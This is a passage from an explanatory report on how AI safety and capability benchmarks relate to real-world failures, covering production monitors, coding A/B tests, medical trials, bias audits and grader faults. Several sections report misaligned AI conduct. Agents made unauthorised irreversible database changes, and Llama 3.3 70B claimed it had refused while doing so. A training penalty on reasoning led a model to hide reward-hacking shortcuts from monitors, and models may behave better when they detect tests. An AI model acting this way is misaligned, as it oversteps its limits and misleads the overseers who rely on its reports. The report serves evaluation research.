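False alarms can be just as damaging when the behaviour is rare. GPT-5.4's production rate for extremism, 4.6 per 100,000, amounts to about 32 flagged replies in a sample of 700,000. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 50,000, about 14 of those 32 would be mistakes. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, but they report no error rates in this study that a reader could use to correct the figures. OpenAI acknowledges that its judge for false statements of fact, the behaviour flagged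 most often in GPT-5.4's live traffic, has lower precision than the others.

OpenAI's reports give reasons to doubt that errors always affect every model equally, and unequal errors can distort comparisons between models. In the simulation described in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.5 appeared to state false facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models.

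Judges also rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and models differ in how much they reveal there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra did better on other alignment tests too, so the improvement may be real, but the flags alone are not enough to tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour rather than less revealing reasoning.

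Human labels exist for a small part of this system. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI staff identified 21 internal coding sessions with serious misbehaviour, and the monitor caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs. It caught 69% of 63 borderline sessions. These figures are for the monitor for internal coding agents, not the judge for ChatGPT conversations, and they don't measure false alarms.

The production rates also describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. The researchers left out business accounts, software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A service that a hospital or housing office builds on GPT-5.4 would mostly fall outside the sample.

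A flag also doesn't measure harm, since a needless request for confirmation and a dangerous reply about self-harm each count as one incident in their categories. Harm often becomes visible only in what the user does next, which a simulation of a single reply cannot include. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user had become unhappy. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, but didn't make clear whether it should delete whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that did, and the mistake became apparent when the user ran it and wrote back that all the data had gone.

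## Do benchmark scores predict outcomes in coding tools, medicine and biased decisions?

Software companies often test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with users who keep the old version. These live A/B experiments record what people do with a model's output, so companies can use them to check a benchmark against real use. Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026) published such a check in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* and found no statistically reliable relation between their benchmark scores and users' behaviour. Researchers studying medicine and bias have made similar comparisons, but mostly with outcomes from experiments, not from deployed systems.

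### Coding suggestions and live users

GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type. Teams at Microsoft wanted one model to replace three, and tested 24 candidate versions in A/B experiments, 20 of which ran to completion. They also scored the candidates on five offline benchmarks, which need no live users. In the experiments, they measured outcomes such as how many suggestions each user accepted or dismissed, and how many accepted characters were still in place five minutes later.

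The teams calculated rank correlations separately for two phases of development, because each phase used a different baseline.

| Offline score | Online outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated editing sessions, total score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Simulated editing sessions, total score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy at completing several lines of code | Characters kept for five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
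| Acceptances ÷ rejections, as predicted by a judge model | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Passes on 19 known problem cases | Characters kept for five minutes | too few data | 0.06 |

None of the correlations met the teams' significance threshold after they corrected for testing many pairs at once. But the study had little statistical power, because each correlation comes from only eight to ten experiments. With samples that small, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce a significant result only about a quarter to a third of the time, even without the correction. The correction covers at least 32 correlations, so if only one were real, it would have to reach roughly 0.85 with ten experiments, or 0.9 with eight, to pass. The strongest observed correlation, 0.84, would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

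The result is therefore weak evidence against the benchmarks. For the correlation of −0.71, the 95% interval runs from −0.95 to −0.09, which includes both a very strong relation and almost none. Selection probably also weakened the correlations, because for most of the project only versions that had done well offline reached users. The experiments thus provide little evidence of how badly a low-scoring version would have done.

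The direction of the correlations is still informative. Versions that scored higher on simulated editing sessions tended to show users more suggestions and have more dismissed, with little gain in acceptances. The teams suggest that this benchmark partly reflects how often a model makes suggestions. The judge model's predictions were more promising, since a better predicted ratio went with fewer dismissals in both phases. The judge benchmark is also the closest to actual use, because it uses recorded editing situations and gives the judge the developer's response to an earlier suggestion.

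A model's benchmark score also doesn't measure the effect of the software around the model. When the teams replaced only the model, dismissals per user rose by 12%. When they combined the same model with four changes to how the editor requests and displays suggestions, dismissals fell by 10%. Neither result would be statistically significant after correcting for the 12 outcomes in each experiment. The model's benchmark scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot predict both outcomes.

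A dismissal is not an external failure label either, because a programmer may dismiss a correct suggestion that appears at a bad moment, or accept code with a hidden fault. During the first phase, staff who tried the model noticed that it was inserting code in the wrong place, which neither the benchmarks nor the A/B experiments had revealed.

### Visible and hidden engineering cases

A benchmark can also overstate performance when only the test cases change. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. A model could test its work on some cases supplied with the task, but its final score depended on hidden cases. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is the estimated best achievable result.

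On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both kinds of case, models averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the others. Three of the strongest models averaged 64 on the visible cases and 48 on the others. Cole and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the "deployment gap", but both scores come from the benchmark. Nobody deployed the solutions, and actual use could add further problems.

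The gap between visible and hidden scores averaged 10.6 points when both sets of cases came from the same source and 23.8 points when the hidden cases differed by design. In one task, models had to detect faults in machine bearings and then do the same for machines they had not seen. Every solution got a perfect score on the visible cases but scored about 70 points lower on the hidden ones.

Visible scores were much better at ranking models, with a correlation of 0.96 between the rankings on visible and hidden cases. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, whose gap of 35 points would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Visible scores also helped choose between several attempts by the same model. Picking the attempt with the best visible score gained about half as much as picking the one with the best hidden score in hindsight. On software tasks, it gained only about a third as much,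 partly because one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

The gap may be smaller than 18 points in ordinary engineering work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading models already did well, which made them more likely to keep tasks with unusually hard hidden cases.

### Medical advice with a person in the conversation

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public use a model that does well on its own. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama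 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They collected 600 responses in each group.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

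The transcripts show two points at which information was lost.

| Share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss occurred because participants often left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. The second occurred because participants often omitted the relevant condition from their final answer even when the model had named it. Models typically suggested more than two conditions, only a third of which were correct, and people were poor at choosing between them. The housing assistant could fail in the same ways if an applicant forgets to mention their income or misunderstands a correct reply.

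Inconsistent advice also contributed. Two participants gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. A stability test might have caught this problem, but it could not have shown how often participants would leave out a symptom.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted the results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' success rates across the 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% but participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

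The second test replaced each participant with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. When simulated patients using GPT-4o chose the right response 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 3 points more often. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten or none of them chose the right response.

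The trial assigned people at random and gave every group the same scenarios, so it is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge does not ensure good decisions by its users. It is weaker evidence about current products, because the models date from 2024 and the participants were acting out a scenario rather than worrying about their own symptoms. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether MedQA would rank a larger set correctly.

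The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world. In one study it cites, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The report infers that some harms appear only in deployment. But these errors appeared in an experiment, so a well-chosen test can reveal at least some of them before release.

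Another of its examples is a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 "real interactions". The number and setting match *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, in which 6,234 US nurses and doctors helped evaluate over 307,000 calls with an AI agent for patient education and follow-up. *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation* (Bhimani, 2025) describes the same programme on behalf of its developer, Hippocratic AI.

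*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) appears to describe the same programme, in which clinicians tested the agent before deployment by speaking to it and flagging safety concerns. If this is the study the report means, "real" needs qualification. The clinicians' judgements are valuable labels because they are independent of any benchmark. But a nurse looking for faults may speak to the agent very differently from a patient, so the share of flagged calls is not a failure rate among patients.

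Unsafe replies from high-scoring models also show only that a high score is no guarantee, not whether higher scores go with fewer unsafe replies.

### Bias tests and biased decisions

Many bias benchmarks use artificial questions designed to provoke a stereotype. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) calls these "trick tests" and compares them with more realistic writing tasks. In one trick test, a model had to decide whether "she" in a sentence referred to a physician or a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English. Each prompt named an occupation, and the researchers counted how often the model made the character male or female.

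The researchers tested seven models from two older families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, and measured bias by distance from an equal split, tendency towards men, and agreement with stereotypes. The medium-sized of the three Llama 2 models was the least biased by all three measures on the trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, whereas a random pick from the three models would be the least biased in three of nine on average. Nine related comparisons of three models are too few to rule out a modest relation between the trick tests and the realistic tasks. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a more realistic test in one setting would not necessarily predict bias in another.

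A model can also associate names with a stereotype without the stereotype affecting its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite and some common. In one test, the models divided 100 points between possible levels of social status, such as the prestige of the person's university. In another, they scored candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared under different surnames with the same qualifications.

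Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more high-status points than common ones, depending on the model. Surnames had almost no effect on decisions. For five of the eight models, the effect fell within a margin that Abdullah X had set in advance, one tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the largest difference in status points, 62.1, but its decision scores differed by only 0.01 points.

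The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.20 (p = 0.63). With eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone is weak evidence either way. The near-zero decision effects are better evidence. They show that a large association does not imply a large bias in these decisions. The result may not extend to other tasks, because the candidates were invented and most prompts told the model how to weigh their qualifications. A surname could matter more when a recruiter asks vaguely for "a good fit". Abdullah X had planned to repeat some tests and try an English-language setting, but cancelled this work because the project had exceeded its budget limit of $6.75.

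*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) helps show whether one bias test can substitute for another, even if it cannot substitute for a decision. The paper reports ten tests of gender bias about occupations, all run on the same ten models. Eight tests detected bias. On the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

The eight tests ranked the models for bias in almost unrelated orders. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 (p = 0.83). The direction of bias also depended on the test format. Models followed male stereotypes when they wrote descriptions of people, but usually favoured women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose, which may be the best response but left it without a score on that test.

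Random variation between questions explains part of the disagreement. The tests had only 12 to 40 questions each, and none would reliably put these ten models in the same order if given a new set of questions. The number of questions needed follows from a standard formula, where r is the current reliability and R the desired one:

required questions = current questions × R(1 − r) ÷ [r(1 − R)]

The hiring test has 12 questions and a reliability of 0.56. Raising that to 0.8 would take about 38 questions. Another test, with a reliability of 0.11, would need about 1,000.

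Guey and colleagues argue that the tests also measure different things, because adding six weaker models made some tests more reliable but the rankings still did not agree. That disagreement is limited evidence, since most of the tests remained unreliable. The expected correlation between two tests cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two of the tests that improved reached reliabilities of 0.71 and 0.22, so their expected correlation would be at most about 0.40 even if they measured the same thing. The opposite directions of bias are stronger evidence, because random variation would not consistently push one format towards men and another towards women.

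### What a score was able to predict

The results depend heavily on what someone wants to predict. Detecting a problem on a test is easiest, because the score only has to differ clearly from zero. Eight of the bias tests could detect a problem even though they couldn't rank the models. The surname study shows that such a finding applies only to the task tested.

Ranking models is harder, especially when they are similar. The models in OWE-Bench scored from 1% to 55% on hidden cases, so a fairly rough measure could put most of them in the right order. But the Copilot candidates were successive versions of one product, and the bias study compared closely similar leading models. A buyer choosing between two good models also has to compare similar ones, so a high correlation across a wide range of models may be of little help.

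Predicting a rate is even harder. In OWE-Bench, visible scores ranked models almost perfectly but were 18 points too high. OpenAI's simulations of deployment also sometimes gave estimates of rates that were far off, even though they replayed real conversations.

A test that resembles the actual task tends to predict outcomes better, as the smaller gaps in OWE-Bench and the judge model's predictions for Copilot suggest. But the test also has to include the people involved. On the same scenarios, the medical models' success rate at naming a relevant condition fell by about 60 points when a person had to describe the symptoms and interpret the reply. The housing office could therefore learn more from watching a few dozen applicants use the assistant than from adding a thousand questions to its test.

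## Why do test scores and observed failures come apart?

A benchmark can count only the kinds of failure that its designers thought to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, of which 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of attacks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Five cover problems familiar from other machine-learning research, such as data that differ from the training data, and only two look for risks that nobody has anticipated. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

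A test's format also limits which failures it can detect. In 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%), the model receives one message and gives one reply. If the housing assistant goes wrong only when an applicant mentions in the fourth message that they are a student, a single-reply test will never detect the failure. Only 72 of the benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out.

### From harm to a number

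A benchmark score usually measures harm only indirectly. The benchmark's designers choose some prompts to represent a broad idea such as safety, and a scoring rule then reduces the model's replies to a number. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, but users' exposure to harm need not fall by half.

An average score can improve while the most serious failures continue. In an invented example, a program rates 100 replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Ten are threats that score 0.90 each, and the other 90 are mildly rude and score about 0.43, so the average is 0.48. The developer makes the model more polite, and the rude replies now score about 0.16. The average falls to 0.23, but users still receive ten threats. Replacing all ten threats with harmless replies and leaving the rude ones alone would probably have prevented more harm, but it would have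 lowered the average only to 0.39.

### Rare and intermittent failures

A test that covers the right situations can still be too small. If a failure has a 0.1% chance of occurring on each use, the chance that 300 independent trials all miss it is:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, or 74%

The same formula shows how much a clean result leaves open. Suppose 300 representative trials produce no failures. The usual 95% upper limit is the failure rate p at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

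(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

A system with a 1% failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the housing office would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the assistant always gets one kind of question wrong, and 1% of applicants ask it. A test with one question from each of 300 applicants would miss the problem about 5% of the time. A test with questions from only 30 applicants, each asked ten times, would also contain 300 trials but would miss the problem 74% of the time.

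Reruns are more useful when a model handles the same task correctly on only some attempts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied this with AI agents that could edit a company's customer-service and IT records. Nine models attempted 20 tasks, usually eight or 16 times each, for 2,128 runs in total. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change that the task did not authorise. In one task, the agent should have stopped to wait for a board's approval before making a change.

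No combination of model and task produced damage on every run. Among the four models that Khurdi used to develop the test, 13 combinations produced damage at least once in eight runs. On average, 80% of the runs in these combinations were clean, so a single run would miss the problem that often. For three other models the figure was 57.5%, but it comes from only five combinations, fewer than the eight Khurdi had decided in advance to require.

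The 80% figure may be too low for agents in general. A combination was included only if it caused damage in at least one of eight runs, so no measured miss rate could exceed 87.5%. If an agent does damage on a task 5% of the time, there is about a two-thirds chance that it will do none in eight runs and the task will be excluded from the calculation.

However, an auditor would normally try more than one task. At the measured rates, running each of the 13 combinations once would reveal some damage at least 94% of the time, although it would not identify all the unsafe tasks. Single trials are least informative about models that rarely do damage. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in 5 of 32 runs, so running every task once would reveal no damage about 84% of the time. An auditor would need to run that one task about 18 times to reduce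 the chance of missing the damage below 5%.

Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage on some runs and not others, so these rates do not show how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) repeated safety prompts instead of agent tasks. Broadwater gave four models, including GPT-4o, about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, first collecting three replies to each prompt, to imitate an ordinary benchmark, and then 100. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower with 100 replies. Much of that drop occurs simply because each extra reply is another chance to fail. A prompt that produces a failure 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three trials, but less than a 1% chance of passing 100.

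Three replies to each of 90 prompts already give a fair, if noisy, estimate of the average failure rate, so the drop doesn't show that the short test got that rate wrong. The extra replies help find prompts that a model usually but not always handles safely, which matters if thousands of people will send something similar.

### Failures of unequal severity

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Such a rate omits how much damage each failure does:

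expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

Suppose the housing office compares two assistants over 100,000 conversations each, and both fail in 1% of them. Each of the first assistant's 1,000 failures delays an applicant's support by one day, for a total of 1,000 days. The second assistant causes 950 one-day delays, but its other 50 failures delay support by 90 days each, for a total of 5,450 days. Even if the second assistant failed half as often, with the same mix of delays, it would cause more than twice as much delay as the first.

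Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Even a severity scale can miss the size of an incident. In one of Khurdi's runs, an agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases, but the run was rated "low" because Khurdi's scale rates a run by its single worst change, and each reassignment counts as low. Khurdi kept the scale because there was no defensible way to decide how many minor changes equal one serious one.

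Real-world harm also depends on how many people use a product, which a failure rate doesn't measure. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on invented conversations with US teenagers about mental health. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. After accounting for severity and how many teenagers were likely to use each product, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. That ratio depends on rough assumptions about usage and on a judge model that matched an expert's rating for 77% of 30 sampled replies. It can help set priorities, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers were harmed.

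A comparison can also change with the definition of failure. Broadwater calculated failure rates for two open-weight models under three definitions, using the same 9,000 replies from each.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful replies and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

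GPT-OSS-20B is better under every definition, but how much better depends on whether an unintelligible reply matters. Such a reply would be a nuisance in a chat window and possibly dangerous in an emergency service.

### The software that produces the score

Sometimes a model's score has little to do with its behaviour. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They checked every stage, from the questions and prompts to the rules for extracting and averaging answers, and found 15 kinds of fault.

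GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the service running it rejected every request. The benchmark limited each reply to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service required a limit of at least 16. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and occasionally found the correct one. When the limit was raised to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

Faults can inflate a score just as much. On another test, the scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the program ignored the other 998, so it reported 100% accuracy. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would give 0.2%. With the settings that Berriche and colleagues standardised across benchmarks, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

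These are the extreme cases. Different rules for extracting an answer changed one model's score by 79.7 percentage points, but the median change among the eight affected models was only 1.3 points. Rankings were less stable than scores. When Berriche and colleagues applied their standard settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Those settings also depend on choices, including the judge model, so the new rankings are not necessarily correct. The audit examined only the reliability of the scores, not their validity.

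Agent benchmarks have more software that can go wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests by changing a database. The grader compares the agent's final database with a correct version, which it builds by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions itself. It leaves the correct version in place.

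Chen's separate program graded each attempt again after the session had ended, when the database contained the correct solution instead of the agent's work. An agent that made no changes and said goodbye would therefore pass the database check. The benchmark's own software doesn't have this problem because it grades each attempt only once.

When Chen used clean databases to replay the recorded actions from 4,320 attempts, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The fault had inflated the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points, enough to change their order. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had been marginally ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus, but after the correction it was almost nine points behind. The text around an agent also affected its score. Translating only the tool descriptions into Chinese raised one agent's corrected success rate by 9.6 points, though Chen limits this result to the configuration tested.

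A grader can also work as intended but miss damage outside what it checks. Khurdi's tasks ran on an existing benchmark whose grader checked whether the agent had reached the goal. In the task that required a board's approval, three models did damage in 20 runs, and the grader marked 18 of these as successes. The agents had altered descriptions, notes or plans, but the grader checked only the parts of the database that the goal mentioned.

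Reading what an agent writes would not have solved the problem. In 12 of 16 runs of this task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but said it had refused. A judge model that read only the transcript could have marked those runs as safe, and so could a panel of judges, because models share many errors. Khurdi had expected this behaviour to be common among models, but it occurred in only one of the 16 damaging runs by GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same task.

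### Training against the measure

A measure can also lose its value when a developer trains a model to score better on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high mark without doing the task as intended. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google's report, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

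In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Anyone measuring progress by counting these mentions would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking shortcuts more often.

### Errors in both directions

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. This is cautious when the test uses ordinary requests, but a test made of deliberately difficult prompts can greatly overstate everyday failure, as OpenAI's harassment prompts did for GPT-5.4. Similarly, Broadwater's results imply about 5,400 harmful replies from Gemma 3N in 100,000 uses only if every user sends a prompt like the ones in the test.

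Yu and colleagues themselves propose a correction for this problem:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in the category

They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a safety benchmark and query shares from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The last column below shows estimates recalculated from their inputs, because the published results for violence and sexual content do not match the formula.

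| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model did worst on violence in the test, but the estimate of real-world failures is almost six times higher for sexual content because users ask about it more often. These estimates may be too high or too low because they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, and that answering any real request in the category is a failure. Many real requests that mention violence are probably harmless.

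Narrow tests can understate failure because they leave out situations where a system does badly. A model that detects a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use. A single test can have errors in both directions, so its score may overstate or understate failure overall.

Suppose the housing team writes a new test made entirely of confusing questions about income, and the assistant answers 8% of them wrongly. Only 5% of real queries are like these. Another 75% are simple, and the assistant gets them all right. In the remaining 20%, applicants paste in a letter, and the test includes no letters. If the assistant fails on 10% of the letters, its overall failure rate is 2.4%, less than a third of the rate on the test. If it fails on half of them, the overall rate is 10.4%, which is higher than the test rate. The test result is the same in both cases, so the team cannot tell from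 it whether 8% is higher or lower than the real failure rate.

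## What can be checked before any labels exist?

Even without failure labels, the housing team can check whether its test responds to differences between assistants, and whether the score depends mainly on the assistant or on the software that tests it. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) combines such checks into a procedure for comparing the safety of models without a labelled safety benchmark. Its example is a Norwegian public agency that wants to run a model on its own computers. Existing Norwegian benchmarks include at most narrow tests of toxicity or bias.

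### Scoring a conversation

Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit, a tool that uses one model to test another. An auditor model plays the user in a written scenario, the tested model replies, and after several turns a judge model grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4 (a pass). For a pack of N scenarios:

score = 100 × sum of the grades ÷ 4N

critical rate = scenarios graded 0 ÷ N

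Suppose two housing assistants each go through four scenarios. One gets a 2 every time, and the other gets 0, 2, 3 and 3. Both score 50, but their critical rates are 0% and 25%, which is why Gautam and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Scores are comparable only if the scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge and settings are the same.

### Three tests of the instrument

Gautam and colleagues say that a scoring tool has "instrumental validity" if it passes three tests. Its scores must separate models already known to differ in safety, the tested model must explain more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge does, and repeated runs must give similar scores. They applied the tests to SimpleAudit with eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law, using Qwen3.5 models of different sizes as the tested model, the auditor and the judge.

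The separation test compared ten runs of each of three ordinary models with ten runs of a version of the same model that had its refusals removed. It measured separation by AUROC, the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of the altered one, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With the two larger local models as auditors and judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Ten runs per version is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the lowest value is 0.71 to 1.00.

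The second test divides up the variation in scores using partial eta-squared:

partial eta-squared = variation due to a factor ÷ (variation due to that factor + unexplained variation)

The results were 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to slightly more than 1 because each calculation leaves the other two factors out of the denominator. For every 100 units of unexplained variation, the tested model accounts for about 107 units, the auditor for 40 and the judge for 33. The tested model therefore accounts for more variation than the other two combined, but changing the auditor or judge can still change a score considerably.

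Part of the tested model's share comes from differences between ordinary and altered models. Among the ordinary models alone, the values were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, and the intervals for the tested model and the auditor overlapped slightly. The largest ordinary model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smallest. For a buyer choosing between two models of similar size, the auditor could matter more than the choice of model.

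If a strict judge takes ten points off every model, the difference between two models stays the same, but the choice of auditor can change that difference. As auditor, GPT-5 made the ordinary models fail so often that their scores nearly converged. A weak auditor can also hide differences by not putting the models under enough pressure.

Weak judges miss serious failures. The smallest judge gave "low" or "pass" to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The two larger local judges missed about 10%, and GPT-5 missed 4% of its own severe cases when it graded them again. These figures treat GPT-5's ratings as correct, so a failure that GPT-5 overlooked does not count as a miss.

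In the rerun test, a single run of an ordinary model typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points, while an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs stabilise a score to within about one point. This overstates the precision, because the nine runs are a subset of the same ten. Leaving out one run moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 ÷ 9 is about 0.9, so any tool whose runs vary this much would give the same result. If the runs are independent, an average of ten would typically be about three points from the long-run average. These figures are for individual scenarios, and the average over a whole pack should be steadier.

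### Borealis or Gemma?

Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models that an agency could run locally, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3. They used 36 Norwegian scenarios in four categories (healthcare, language, public services and safety) and ran each scenario ten times. The table shows Borealis's result minus Gemma's, in percentage points. A positive difference in score favours Borealis, as does a negative difference in critical rate.

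| Parameters | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language | Critical rate, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis did better overall at every size, although its lead at the smallest size is within the random variation between runs. For the largest models, the scores' standard deviations imply a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference, so a six-point lead is unlikely to be chance. In the language category, the largest Borealis model had a higher average score than Gemma but more critical failures, so the safer choice depends on whether the agency cares more about typical replies or the worst ones.

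The evidence for that reversal is weak. The published rates imply that the language category has eight scenarios, or 80 conversations per model, so a difference of 3.8 points is only three conversations. The overall result is better supported, but only for these scenarios, this auditor and this judge. Even the largest Borealis model failed critically in 15.3% of conversations, but the auditor was trying to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often the model would fail Norwegian citizens.

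### Applying the tests to Petri

Petri, Anthropic's tool whose rankings closely matched those from everyday WildChat prompts, also uses an auditor and a judge. Its main purpose is to discover misbehaviour. The auditor can invent tools for the tested model to use, or rewind a conversation and try another approach. The judge then rates the transcript on dozens of dimensions, such as deception of the user. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which announced the tool, warns that overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms" but says relative scores are generally informative. It also advises users to calibrate the judge against transcripts that people have read.

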